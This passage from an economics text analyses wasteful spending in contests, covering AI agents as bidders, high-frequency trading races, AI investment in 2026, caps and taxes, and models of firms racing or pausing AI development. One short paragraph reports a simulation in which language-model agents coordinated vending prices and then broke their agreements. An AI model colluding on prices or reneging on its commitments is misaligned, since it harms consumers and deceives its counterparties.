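A firm that bids for itself has the whole prize at stake, so it outspends a rival's consultant. Both firms therefore do their own bidding and earn 25. They keep the saving only if both must hire, as when a court hears only licensed lawyers. A consultant's skill can also make hiring worthwhile. A firm facing a rival that bids for itself gains from hiring if the consultant gets at least 1.8 times as much effort out of each dollar.

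### Committing to an aggressive agent

An agent can also be useful because it won't change its mind. Suppose R = 1, one road firm values the contract at 100 and the other values it at 50. One of them may be able to send an agent with fixed orders, which the other sees before choosing its own effort:

| | Stronger firm spends | Weaker firm spends | Stronger firm's profit | Weaker firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
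| Neither commits | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Stronger firm commits | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Weaker firm commits | 18.8 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 6.3 |

The stronger firm does best to order its agent to spend 50 whatever happens, because the weaker firm then gives up. Total spending rises from 33 to 50. The weaker firm does best to commit to spending less than it otherwise would. Its rival then spends less too, both firms earn more, and total spending falls to 25. When R = 1, two equal firms gain nothing from committing to spend more or less, because a small change in one firm's spending doesn't change the other's best response.

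Handing a decision to software is one way to commit to a course of action. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which autonomous agents seemed to have this effect, because participants who had delegated couldn't change course mid-game or react emotionally to what others did.

### When the agent is an AI system

An AI system earns no share of the prize, and the firm pays for its computing. If the system does exactly what the firm would have done, two equal firms spend 25 each again, and the saving from hired consultants disappears. Cheaper effort doesn't restore that saving, because D doesn't depend on c.

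The way firms pay for AI can push spending higher still. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers agents whose user sees the final output but not the choices behind it, and points to a problem with the usual practice of charging per token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. A provider paid by the token earns more when its agent works longer, unlike the consultant, who keeps more of the fee by working less. If both firms' agents did 50 percent more work than the firms wanted, each firm would pay 37.5, and D would be 75 percent. A success fee would give the provider the consultant's incentive to work less, provided that the provider also paid for the computing.

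Firms rarely show a rival the instructions they give an AI agent, and this secrecy removes the gain from committing. Suppose the stronger firm secretly orders its agent to spend 50. The weaker firm doesn't know that it should give up, so it spends 11.1 as before. The stronger firm then earns 31.8, compared with 44.4 if it hadn't committed. However, two equal firms offer their consultants a success fee of one third whether or not they can see each other's contracts.

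When an AI agent's effort costs little and its rivals can't see its instructions, it doesn't hold back as a consultant would, and it can't deter rivals as a visible commitment could. Two equal firms therefore spend as much as they would if they did their own bidding, or somewhat more if they pay by the token and don't monitor the work.

### When both sides use the same intermediary

Rivals may also hand their bidding to the same platform, which could tell both to bid less. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, prove that this arrangement fails in a large class of two-player contests if the platform can't punish a client for leaving.

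Suppose a platform tells two equal firms competing for a prize of 100 to spend 5 each, so that each expects a net gain of 45. A firm would then leave the platform, because it could expect a net gain of 60 by spending 17.4 against the other's 5.

The platform might try a more complicated plan, such as varying the amounts at random or letting the firms take turns to win. To see why no plan works, suppose a firm considers leaving and always spending 25. If the plan has the firms spend x₁ and x₂, add what firm 1 would gain by leaving alone to what firm 2 would gain by leaving alone. The total is g(x₁) + g(x₂), where

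g(x) = 2,500 ÷ (25 + x) + x − 75

This is zero when x is 25 and positive otherwise, so under every plan except the ordinary equilibrium, at least one firm would do better on average by leaving. The calculation works because the firms' chances of winning always add up to 1.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's result applies to any two-player contest with an equilibrium in which each contestant bids a fixed amount and would lose by changing it. The contestants may value the prize differently and have different costs. Under Tullock's rule with equal contestants, the result covers every R below 2.

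The all-pay auction between the two carriers has no such equilibrium, but a similar calculation gives the same answer. If a platform's plan let each carrier keep an average profit of u, it would have to ensure that neither could gain by leaving the plan and making a fixed bid. This holds for every possible bid only if each carrier spends at least (V − u)² ÷ 2V on average. That leaves each with less than u unless u is zero, so the two carriers still use up the whole prize.

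A platform that can punish firms for leaving has far more power. It could tell both firms to spend nothing and threaten that, if one leaves, it will spend 100 on behalf of the other. A firm that left could not make a profit against that spending, so both would stay and keep 50 each.

### Agents that meet again

Rivals that meet repeatedly can punish each other without a platform. Suppose two equal firms spend nothing until one of them breaks the arrangement, then both spend the equilibrium amount in every later contest. With R = 1 and V = 100, a firm that breaks it by spending a tiny amount gains almost 100 once, but then gets 25 per contest instead of 50. Restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another contest is always at least two thirds. With R = 2, the firms would gain nothing from later contests, so a chance of one half is enough. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain in contests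 that would otherwise be the most wasteful.

People seem to show little of this restraint in the laboratory. In Sheremeta's review, overspending was slightly lower in experiments that kept the same opponents in every round, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Whether AI agents do better may depend on how they learn. Language models and algorithms that learn by trial and error have kept prices above the competitive level, but *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) finds that price-setting agents converged to competitive prices when they avoided choices that are always worse than some alternative. It also finds that collusion is possible among "no-regret" algorithms, which learn until no single fixed choice would have earned more over the whole period.

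In the contests that Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg cover, no-regret algorithms can't collude. An algorithm has no regret under the same condition that it would not gain by leaving the platform, and only the equilibrium satisfies that condition. Two such algorithms would learn to spend 25 each. *Agentic Markets* (2025) studies agents that adjust their effort a little at a time, and identifies a range of starting points from which they are sure to reach the equilibrium of a Tullock contest. Neither result covers agents that remember a rival's behaviour and retaliate.

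Language models sometimes try to agree on restraint. Vending Times (2026) reports on a simulation by Andon Labs in which models ran vending machines on a San Francisco street and began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two by Sol and one by Kimi, and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The theory predicts such breaches when agreements carry no penalty, but this was a market rather than a contest for a fixed prize, and the balance also reflects how well each model ran its business.

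### What language models do in contests

How much of the prize AI agents would use up depends on which of several patterns they follow. With R = 1, the difference could be very large:

| How the contestants spend | D with two contestants | D with nine contestants |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium amount | 50 percent | 89 percent |
| As people did in Lim and colleagues' experiment | 65 percent | 293 percent |
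| One fifth of the equilibrium amount | 10 percent | 18 percent |

If AI systems merely calculated correctly, firms that used to overspend would keep more of the prize by letting the systems bid. This gain would be largest in crowded contests, where people do worst.

Nobody has yet tested which pattern is right. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collected 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, none of which used Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Teo expects models to choose the textbook solution in well-known games because it appears often in their training data, while errors and emotions also affect people's choices. In a Tullock contest between two models, that would mean a D of 50 percent.

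Some evidence from auctions fits this prediction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports more than 1,000 auction experiments with language models. The models didn't reproduce people's bids, and a model trained to reason bid close to the equilibrium.

Language models' behavior in games about cooperation fits the standard theory of self-interested players poorly. In theory, players who care only about their own payoff never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Across ten cooperation games, including several prisoner's dilemmas, average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents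 in Games*, also found that language models tend to cooperate instead of settling on the equilibrium when they repeatedly divide resources or choose how much to produce.

Teo's follow-up supports the same conclusion. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5 family in a game where four players can pay into a common pot. The textbook answer is to pay nothing. People start by paying about half of their money and pay less each round, but the models' payments stayed level or rose, and they didn't stop paying in the last round. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and apply a fixed level of reasoning throughout. If models behave like this in contests, one that starts by overspending may keep doing so.

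Affonso's games include an all-pay auction, but the paper reports its results only as part of an index of competitiveness, which also covers two other auctions and a game in which players divide troops among battlefields. All 25 models score between 0.28 and 0.38 on this index. The narrow range suggests that different companies' models compete in similar ways, but the index isn't a share of the prize and can't be converted into D. The most capable models played only against fixed strategies, never each other, and only once in each setting.

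The results on cooperation are more informative about whether AI agents could sustain restraint. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent didn't. That is close to what contestants who meet repeatedly need, since it rewards restraint and punishes a breach. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time until the ninth of ten rounds and never in the last one, so its restraint depended on there being future rounds. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

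A rival that knows which model a firm uses might therefore predict how its agent will behave, even without seeing the instructions. But that knowledge can quickly become outdated. Among the small OpenAI models that Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent. An update to one firm's model could therefore end cooperation that was profitable for both firms. Affonso's models also had no employer telling them to win, and a firm's instructions might override a model's default behavior.

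People may behave differently when they face an AI system. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, a game in which more steps of reasoning lead to lower numbers. They guessed lower against language models than against people, apparently because they expected the models to reason well. But both models, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50, the number a player would choose without reasoning about the others. A mistake like this would matter less in a Tullock contest between two equals. With a prize of 100, expecting a rival to spend 36 instead of 25 lowers a player's best response only from 25 to 24.

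Experiments on AI models in contests would be easy to run. Teo suggests comparing contests against named opponents with contests against an anonymous group, on the theory that people respond to the difference and models don't. Another simple test would give models Sheremeta's two budgets, 40 and 60. A model that calculates its bid would spend 22.5 with either budget, while one that imitates people would spend more with the larger one.

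## Measuring dissipation: high-frequency trading and spending on AI

Laboratory experiments on contests fix the prize and record every dollar that contestants spend. In a real market, anyone who wants to calculate D has to find out:

- what the prize is worth
- what all the contestants spent, including those that lost
- what they would have spent without the contest

The last amount matters because some spending has nothing to do with rivals. If the two road firms each spend $100,000 on a bid for a $1 million prize, D looks like 20 percent. But suppose a firm with no rival would still have to spend $10,000 on a basic proposal. The contest then accounts for only $180,000 of the $200,000, and D is 18 percent:

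D = (total spending − spending without the contest) ÷ V

High-frequency trading firms use software that reacts within millionths of a second, so nobody can review individual orders. Economists have measured the prize in this contest unusually well, but they know much less about what firms spend to win it.

### Why getting faster doesn't shrink the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in and around New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price of one moves, the price of the other should follow. Until it does, a firm can make a nearly riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

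As firms got faster, the median duration of a price gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. But the median profit per gap stayed at about 0.08 index points, and the number of gaps rose and fell with the market's volatility instead of declining, so firms were still competing for the same prize. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

Speed is a form of effort, but a 14-fold increase in speed doesn't mean a 14-fold increase in spending, because computers and communications also became cheaper. One visible part of the spending is the cable that Spread Networks finished between Chicago and New York in 2010. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. That cost equals four years of the prize from the S&P 500 trade, but firms could use the cable for many other trades, so dividing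 the cost by the prize wouldn't give D.

The prize exists because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose a firm offers to sell 10,000 shares of the fund at $100.00, and news from Chicago makes them worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while nine other firms try to buy the shares first. If the cancellation arrives first, the seller avoids a $500 loss. Otherwise, the fastest buyer gains $500. If all ten firms are equally fast, the seller cancels in time only one time in ten. Firms that make such offers have to recover these losses, so they charge other investors slightly more to trade.

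Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold auctions at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second, instead of trading continuously. Each auction would treat all the orders since the last one as simultaneous and set a single price. A firm that was 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would benefit only if news came early enough for it to make the auction deadline but too late for them. At that interval, this would happen once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, the firms that wanted the underpriced shares would bid the price up to about $100.05, leaving no profit for the fastest firm.

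### Finding the losers

The S&P 500 trade is only one of many, and ordinary market data don't show how often firms race for the others. These data record trades and successful cancellations but not the attempts that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, captured those attempts by using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the error messages it sends to firms that acted too late. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

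They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one was trying to trade, while the others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the same time.

No two messages arrive at exactly the same time if the clock is precise enough, so Aquilina and colleagues asked whether the second sender could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond. A second message that arrived within the sum of those times had to be a response to the same news as the first. They also capped this window at 500 microseconds.

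For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, the study found an average of 537 races per share per day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day for an average share but accounted for 22 percent of the value traded.

The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. Over a year, the races in British shares were worth about £60 million. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to about $4.8 billion for stock markets worldwide in 2018. The estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how broadly they defined a race. For these worldwide figures, they assumed that other countries' exchanges work like London's, and they left out bonds, currencies and futures.

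### What the races don't show about spending

These estimates measure V, the prize. Firms pay for microwave links, specialised chips, space next to the exchange's computers and highly skilled engineers to win races, but the exchange's records don't include these costs. If firms worldwide spent $3 billion a year on speed because of these races, D would be 130 percent using the lowest estimate of the prize and 36 percent using the highest.

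We can't use theory to fill the gap unless we know R and how easily new firms can enter. In the model by Budish and colleagues, firms keep entering until their spending on speed equals the whole prize, so D is 100 percent by assumption. In the London races, six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both wins and losses, which gives some reason to doubt that entry is so easy. If those firms had advantages that newcomers couldn't buy, they may have kept much of the prize.

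It is also unclear how decisive spending is. Within a race, the faster message nearly always wins. In about 4 percent of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's but lost because of small random delays inside the exchange. But firms choose their equipment in advance and use it in thousands of races. The most successful firm won 21 percent of FTSE 100 races and was the first loser in another 18 percent. Over a year, spending on speed seems to buy a share of the wins, so the R for annual spending could be much lower than the R for a single race. With six equal firms and a prize of $4.8 billion, Tullock's rule predicts total spending of $4 billion if R = 1 but only $2 billion if R = 0.5.

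Researchers would also need to know how much trading firms would spend on speed if being slightly faster than rivals had no value. They could estimate this by comparing the firms' spending before and after an exchange switched to batch auctions, provided the exchange was large enough to affect the firms' investment plans.

### The reply that faster trading helps investors

Aquilina and colleagues agree with defenders of high-frequency trading that computers have made trading much cheaper for investors than it was when people shouted orders on trading floors. But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the race over the last few microseconds. Batch auctions would keep trading automated, so investors would keep those savings.

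Speed could still help if it let firms cancel outdated offers in time, since they could then make better offers to begin with. In London, the six fastest firms tried to cancel in 35 percent of races, compared with 8 percent for the others. But when they failed, they lost almost as much per pound traded as slower firms did.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent, though the figure ranges from 7 to 42 percent depending on how they define a race. An investor who buys £10,000 of shares outside a race would save about 50 pence, and a pension fund that trades £10 billion a year would save about half a million pounds.

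Investors bear this cost whatever D is. If trading firms spent nothing on speed, they would keep the whole prize as profit, and the investors would be no better off. D measures only how much of that money the firms use up competing for it.

### AI investment in 2026

For high-frequency trading, researchers have a good estimate of the prize and a poor one of the spending. For the companies that build AI infrastructure, it is the other way round. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up capital spending, which is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year have grown since January:

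| | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total is nearly three times what it was two years ago. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but in February Fortune (2026) described the plans as far more concentrated on AI computing than earlier investment was.

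Much of the money is borrowed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Bank's broader total of just over $4 trillion for six companies, which covers existing debt and obligations such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

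This borrowing should not be counted separately in D, because the bonds help pay for the data centres and adding them to capital spending would count the same money twice. But D leaves out what lenders lose if a company can't repay its bonds.

Revenue and reported losses don't reveal D either. A company that buys a data centre for $100 billion and expects to use it for five years typically subtracts $20 billion a year from its profits, even if it paid the full price upfront. Its accounts can therefore look healthy while it is spending the most. A young AI company might report large losses because it is trying to outspend its rivals, or because it is building capacity for customers who will pay later.

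### Is the AI race an all-pay auction?

AI investment is only partly like an all-pay auction, in which every company pays and only the biggest spender wins, though people often describe it that way. A company can't take back its spending if its rivals do better, but it still owns data centres and chips that it can rent out or sell, so only the value it can't recover is like a losing bid.

The biggest spender doesn't win everything, either. Amazon plans to spend the most this year, but *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in cloud services at Microsoft and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The prize is also not fixed if AI services attract customers who weren't buying anything similar before.

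The amounts don't fit the theory very well. Amazon's plan is about 1.6 times Meta's, but in an all-pay auction among four equal contestants, the largest bid would be within 1.6 times the smallest only about 3 times in 1,000. Each plan includes some spending the company would do without the contest, which may make the plans look more similar than the bids. If we subtract $100 billion from each plan for this, Amazon's remaining spending is three times Meta's, and the chance of a ratio that small or smaller rises to about 3 percent. This test assumes that the companies are equal and choose their spending once without seeing one another's plans, but in fact they announce their plans and revise them every few months.

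All four raised their plans between January and October. They could have been responding to one another or to rising demand from their customers. Microsoft's latest change was a $5 billion cut, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering capacity late. To detect rivalry, a researcher would have to find cases in which one company unexpectedly raised its spending while demand for the others' services stayed the same, and see whether the others raised theirs too.

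### How far D moves with the assumed prize

Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* cites figures from the data company FactSet that put large technology companies' spending on data centres and chips at roughly $1.5 trillion for 2026 and 2027 together. It argues that the companies may be competing for control of the infrastructure that the digital economy will run on. The prize would be enormous if one or two of them gained that control, because they could charge high prices for years, but there might be hardly any prize if AI computing became a commodity with many suppliers.

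Suppose the prize is extra profit of $100 billion a year that lasts indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth $1 trillion today. If the extra profit is $500 billion a year, the prize is worth $5 trillion. D also depends on how much of the spending the companies would have done anyway to serve paying customers:

| Share of spending due to the contest | Amount | D if the prize is $1 trillion | D if the prize is $5 trillion |
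|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1.5 trillion | 150 percent | 30 percent |
| Half | $750 billion | 75 percent | 15 percent |
| One fifth | $300 billion | 30 percent | 6 percent |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but the highest D in the table is 25 times the lowest. We can't tell from the companies' $1.5 trillion in spending alone whether they are wasting most of the prize or very little of it.

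Spending of $1.5 trillion on the contest would imply a prize of at least that much only if companies calculate correctly and so don't spend more on average than the prize is worth. But companies may be overconfident, and contestants in experiments often spend more than the prize. The inference also assumes that D is no higher than 100 percent, which is part of what needs to be measured.

Paying customers don't rule out waste either, because the customers may be in contests of their own. When the road firms pay for computing to polish their bids, a cloud company records the payments as revenue. Strong cloud growth could therefore come partly from firms that are using up their own gains from AI. Researchers would have to study the firms that buy AI services to find out whether it does.

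### Data that would settle the question for adopters

Public tenders would be a good place to start, because governments often record who bid and which bids lost. For each tender, a researcher would need the winner's profit on the contract before bidding costs, and every bidder's spending on staff and computing. AI providers' usage logs could supply the computing costs if firms labelled their work by tender. Contracts awarded without competition could show what firms spend on a proposal when they have no rivals.

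Losses from unchecked errors are harder to measure because they are rare. If 1 percent of bids lead to a serious loss, there is a 37 percent chance that a sample of 100 bids will contain no such loss. A researcher would need data on thousands of bids and on several years of appeals, exclusions and lawsuits.

Other markets could copy the method that worked in London. The online exchange where two carriers' AI systems race for haulage jobs could record every attempt to accept a job, including those that came too late. These records would show how often the carriers race, how close the races are and what the jobs are worth, but the carriers would still have to disclose what they spend on speed.

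Researchers could also measure the share of the gain from AI that firms lose, even without knowing the prize. They would need to know what a typical bid cost before AI, what a bid of the same quality would cost with AI, and what firms spend on a bid now, including expected losses from errors. Suppose these amounts are $100,000, $40,000 and $85,000. AI could have saved each firm $60,000, but each saves only $15,000, so the firms have lost 75 percent of the gain. Accounting records might contain the first amount and most of the third. To find the second, researchers could ask firms to recreate a sample of their old bids with AI, check them as carefully as before, and record the cost.

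## Restraint: caps, taxes, monitoring and agreements

The two road firms would both earn more if they both checked every page, but the last of the argument's five premises is that nothing binds them to do so. A government or the buyer could restrain them by taxing effort, limiting it or rewarding it less. The firms could also try to agree on restraint between themselves.

### Taxing effort

Suppose a government charges contestants a tax of t on every unit of effort, perhaps through a tax on computing power. A unit then costs them c + t instead of c. Since the cost of effort doesn't affect what equal contestants spend under Tullock's rule, each one's total outlay is the same as before:

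(c + t)·x = R·V(n − 1) ÷ n²

But each contestant buys less effort, and a fraction t/(c + t) of its outlay goes to the government.

With two firms, V = 100, R = 1 and c = 1, each firm buys 25 units of effort for 25. With a tax of 1 per unit, each buys 12.5 units and pays 12.5 for them plus 12.5 in tax. The firms still spend 50 in total, so D stays at 50 percent, but the contest uses up only 25 in real resources. Raising this tax always saves more resources, unlike the tax on automation, which has a best rate.

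The firms gain only if the government returns the tax revenue, and the size of the gain depends on how it does so. If it divides the revenue equally, each firm gets back half of any tax it pays, so it buys 16.7 units of effort and keeps 33.3. If the government instead gives each firm the tax its rival paid, a firm can't increase its refund by buying more effort, so each buys 12.5 units and keeps 37.5.

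A tax can also protect outsiders. In the earlier example of firms that bear only half the losses from their AI systems' errors, each firm chose 50 units of autonomy and imposed an expected loss of 25 on others. A tax of ½ per unit would bring each firm back to 25 units. Its own outlay would stay at 25, half of it in tax, and the expected loss to outsiders would fall to 12.5, which the tax revenue would be just enough to cover.

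All these restraints require the government to measure effort. A tax on computing power doesn't stop a firm from improving its odds by skipping human review, and may encourage it to do so.

### Why a cap can raise spending

A minimum standard of human review limits how far a firm can loosen its controls to get ahead, so it acts as a cap on one kind of effort. A strict cap saves money when the competitors are equal. In an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, two equal carriers spend a total of 100 on average. If neither may spend more than 20, both spend 20, and each gains 30 on average after subtracting what it spent.

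*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) proves that a cap can raise total spending when contestants are unequal. Take the two firms from the earlier all-pay auction that value a contract at 100 and 50. Without a cap, they spend 37.5 in total on average, because the stronger firm can always outbid the weaker one. With a cap of 20, the stronger firm can no longer outbid a rival that spends 20, so the weaker firm can spend that amount for an even chance of winning, which is worth 25 to it. Both firms spend 20, for a total of 40.

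| Cap | Total spending | Stronger firm's chance of winning | Stronger firm's profit | Weaker firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75 percent | 50 | 0 |
| 24 | 48 | 50 percent | 26 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 50 percent | 30 | 5 |
| 15 | 30 | 50 percent | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 percent | 40 | 15 |

Any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises spending. A cap of 15 lowers it, but the firms' combined profit still falls, from 50 to 45, because the contract goes more often to the firm that values it less. Their combined profit rises only if the cap is below 12.5.

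A cap can also draw in firms that would otherwise stay out. Suppose two more firms value the contract at 45 and 40. Neither competes without a cap, but under a cap of 14, the firm that values it at 45 can spend 14 for a one-in-three chance, worth 15, so it joins. The three active firms spend 42 in total. The firm that values the contract at 40 stays out because it would have to spend 14 for a one-in-four chance, worth only 10.

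These results assume that the organiser tosses a coin when firms bid the same amount. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) showed that other tie-breaking rules lead to other equilibria. If the original two firms face a cap of 20 and the stronger one wins every tie, it can guarantee itself the contract by spending 20. The weaker firm then spends nothing 80 percent of the time, and total spending averages only 18. An authority would have to know which firm is stronger to use this rule.

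Whoever sets a cap would rarely know enough to predict whether it will backfire. Matĕjka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always reduces the spending expected before anyone knows how much the contestants value the prize. A general standard of human review that applies to thousands of tenders may therefore reduce total spending even if it raises spending in some of them.

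### When firms can get around the cap

Che and Gale's cap is absolute, but many real caps are not. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, give the example of Israel's 1999 election, after which the winning candidate's party had to pay a $3.2 million fine for exceeding a spending cap and raising money illegally. American football teams have used signing bonuses to get around a salary cap.

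Kaplan and Wettstein assume that contestants can exceed the cap at an extra cost that rises smoothly with their bids. In the all-pay auction with values of 100 and 50, the cap then lowers bids, but total outlay stays at 37.5 and the stronger firm still wins 75 percent of the time. If the extra cost is a fine, the cap works like a tax and the government receives part of the outlay. If firms instead switch to less effective ways of competing, nobody receives that part.

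A rule that a person must approve every AI-written bid could fail in the same way. A firm might hire someone to approve hundreds of bids a day without reading them. It would then pay that person's wages and still bear almost all the risk from errors.

### Making effort matter less

The organiser can also lower R. Under Tullock's rule, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 halves what equal contestants spend. The roads authority could do this by scoring bids in broad bands and drawing lots within the best band. Batch auctions on stock exchanges make speed less decisive, since a tiny lead seldom changes the result.

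Dividing the prize has a similar effect. If the authority gives each firm 30 percent of the roads whatever it bids, the firms compete only for the remaining 40 percent. With R = 1, total spending falls from 50 to 20. In an all-pay auction, average total spending would fall from 100 to 40.

Both methods make it less likely that the work goes to whoever would do it best. If two firms value a contract at 100 and 50, the first wins 67 percent of the time when R = 1 but only 59 percent when R = 0.5. Firms that are sure of part of the work also have less reason to offer better repairs.

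### When each rival would stop if the other did

Rivals may want to hold back without being forced to. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such a pause difficult.

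In one model, two firms improve a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can restart. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While the leader is still advancing, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they will race only so far. Eventually the hazard is at least as large as the percentage by which further progress would raise a firm's profit, so the firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

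The limit depends on how strongly a lead affects the division of the prize. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms race no further than the point where the hazard h satisfies

h = a + s/2

Here a is the rate at which a firm's own progress would raise its profit if market shares stayed the same, and s measures how strongly a lead changes those shares. Suppose a is 30 percent a year and the hazard of a disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows. If s is zero, the firms always split the market equally and stop after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of a disaster by then. If s is 1, a one-year lead gives a firm 73 percent of the market, and the firms may race for about three and a half years, with a 78 percent chance of a disaster.

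### Slow detection and distrust

A firm's decision to stop may take time to become known. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a case in which the hazard is already so high that both firms would gain if they both stopped now. If the unit of time is a year, a race leads to disaster after one year on average. Racing until then is worth about 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, compared with 10 years of current profit if both stop now.

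A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. In this case, stopping first is still better than racing forever if the rival would notice within 15 years on average, because even a small chance of ending the race before a disaster is worth a lot. If the rival would take longer to notice, racing forever is an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

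Faster detection rules out endless racing here, but each firm still prefers its rival to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the average overshoot beyond the earlier limit shrinks towards zero in proportion to the detection time.

This assumes that each firm is sure the other is rational. Suppose instead that each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. Either the firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

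| Average time to notice a stop | Is it worth stopping on an agreed date? | Is it worth stopping first? | What can happen if both firms are rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | Yes, if the rival plans to | No | Both stop on the date, or both race until disaster |
| One year | No | No | Both race until disaster |
| Six months | No | Yes | One stops and the other follows |

Faster detection at first makes matters worse because it makes it safer for a firm to keep racing past the agreed date until it has seen its rival stop. If confirming that the rival has stopped takes four years, a disaster will probably come first, so a firm does better to trust its rival and stop on the date. If it takes one year, waiting is less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile.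 Even then, there may be equilibria in which two rational firms are likely to race until disaster.

With these values, improving detection does this kind of damage only if each firm thinks its rival has between about a 7 and 12 percent chance of stopping. If each firm thinks the chance is below about 5 percent, detection can't stop the race, however fast it is. More trust and faster detection together make restraint much easier.

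The results also assume that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If a firm can resume, its rival may have reason to keep racing past the limit. If existing systems remain dangerous, a high hazard can prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little left to protect.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, relax both assumptions. Each of two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full racing speed. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of full racing speed. A disaster is possible only when the leading system exceeds what safety research and institutions can handle, and it remains possible during a pause until they catch up.

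The firms pace themselves if they both advance at the rate g. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of a, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of b, and the hazard above the safe level is a constant h. Three outcomes are possible:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
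- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

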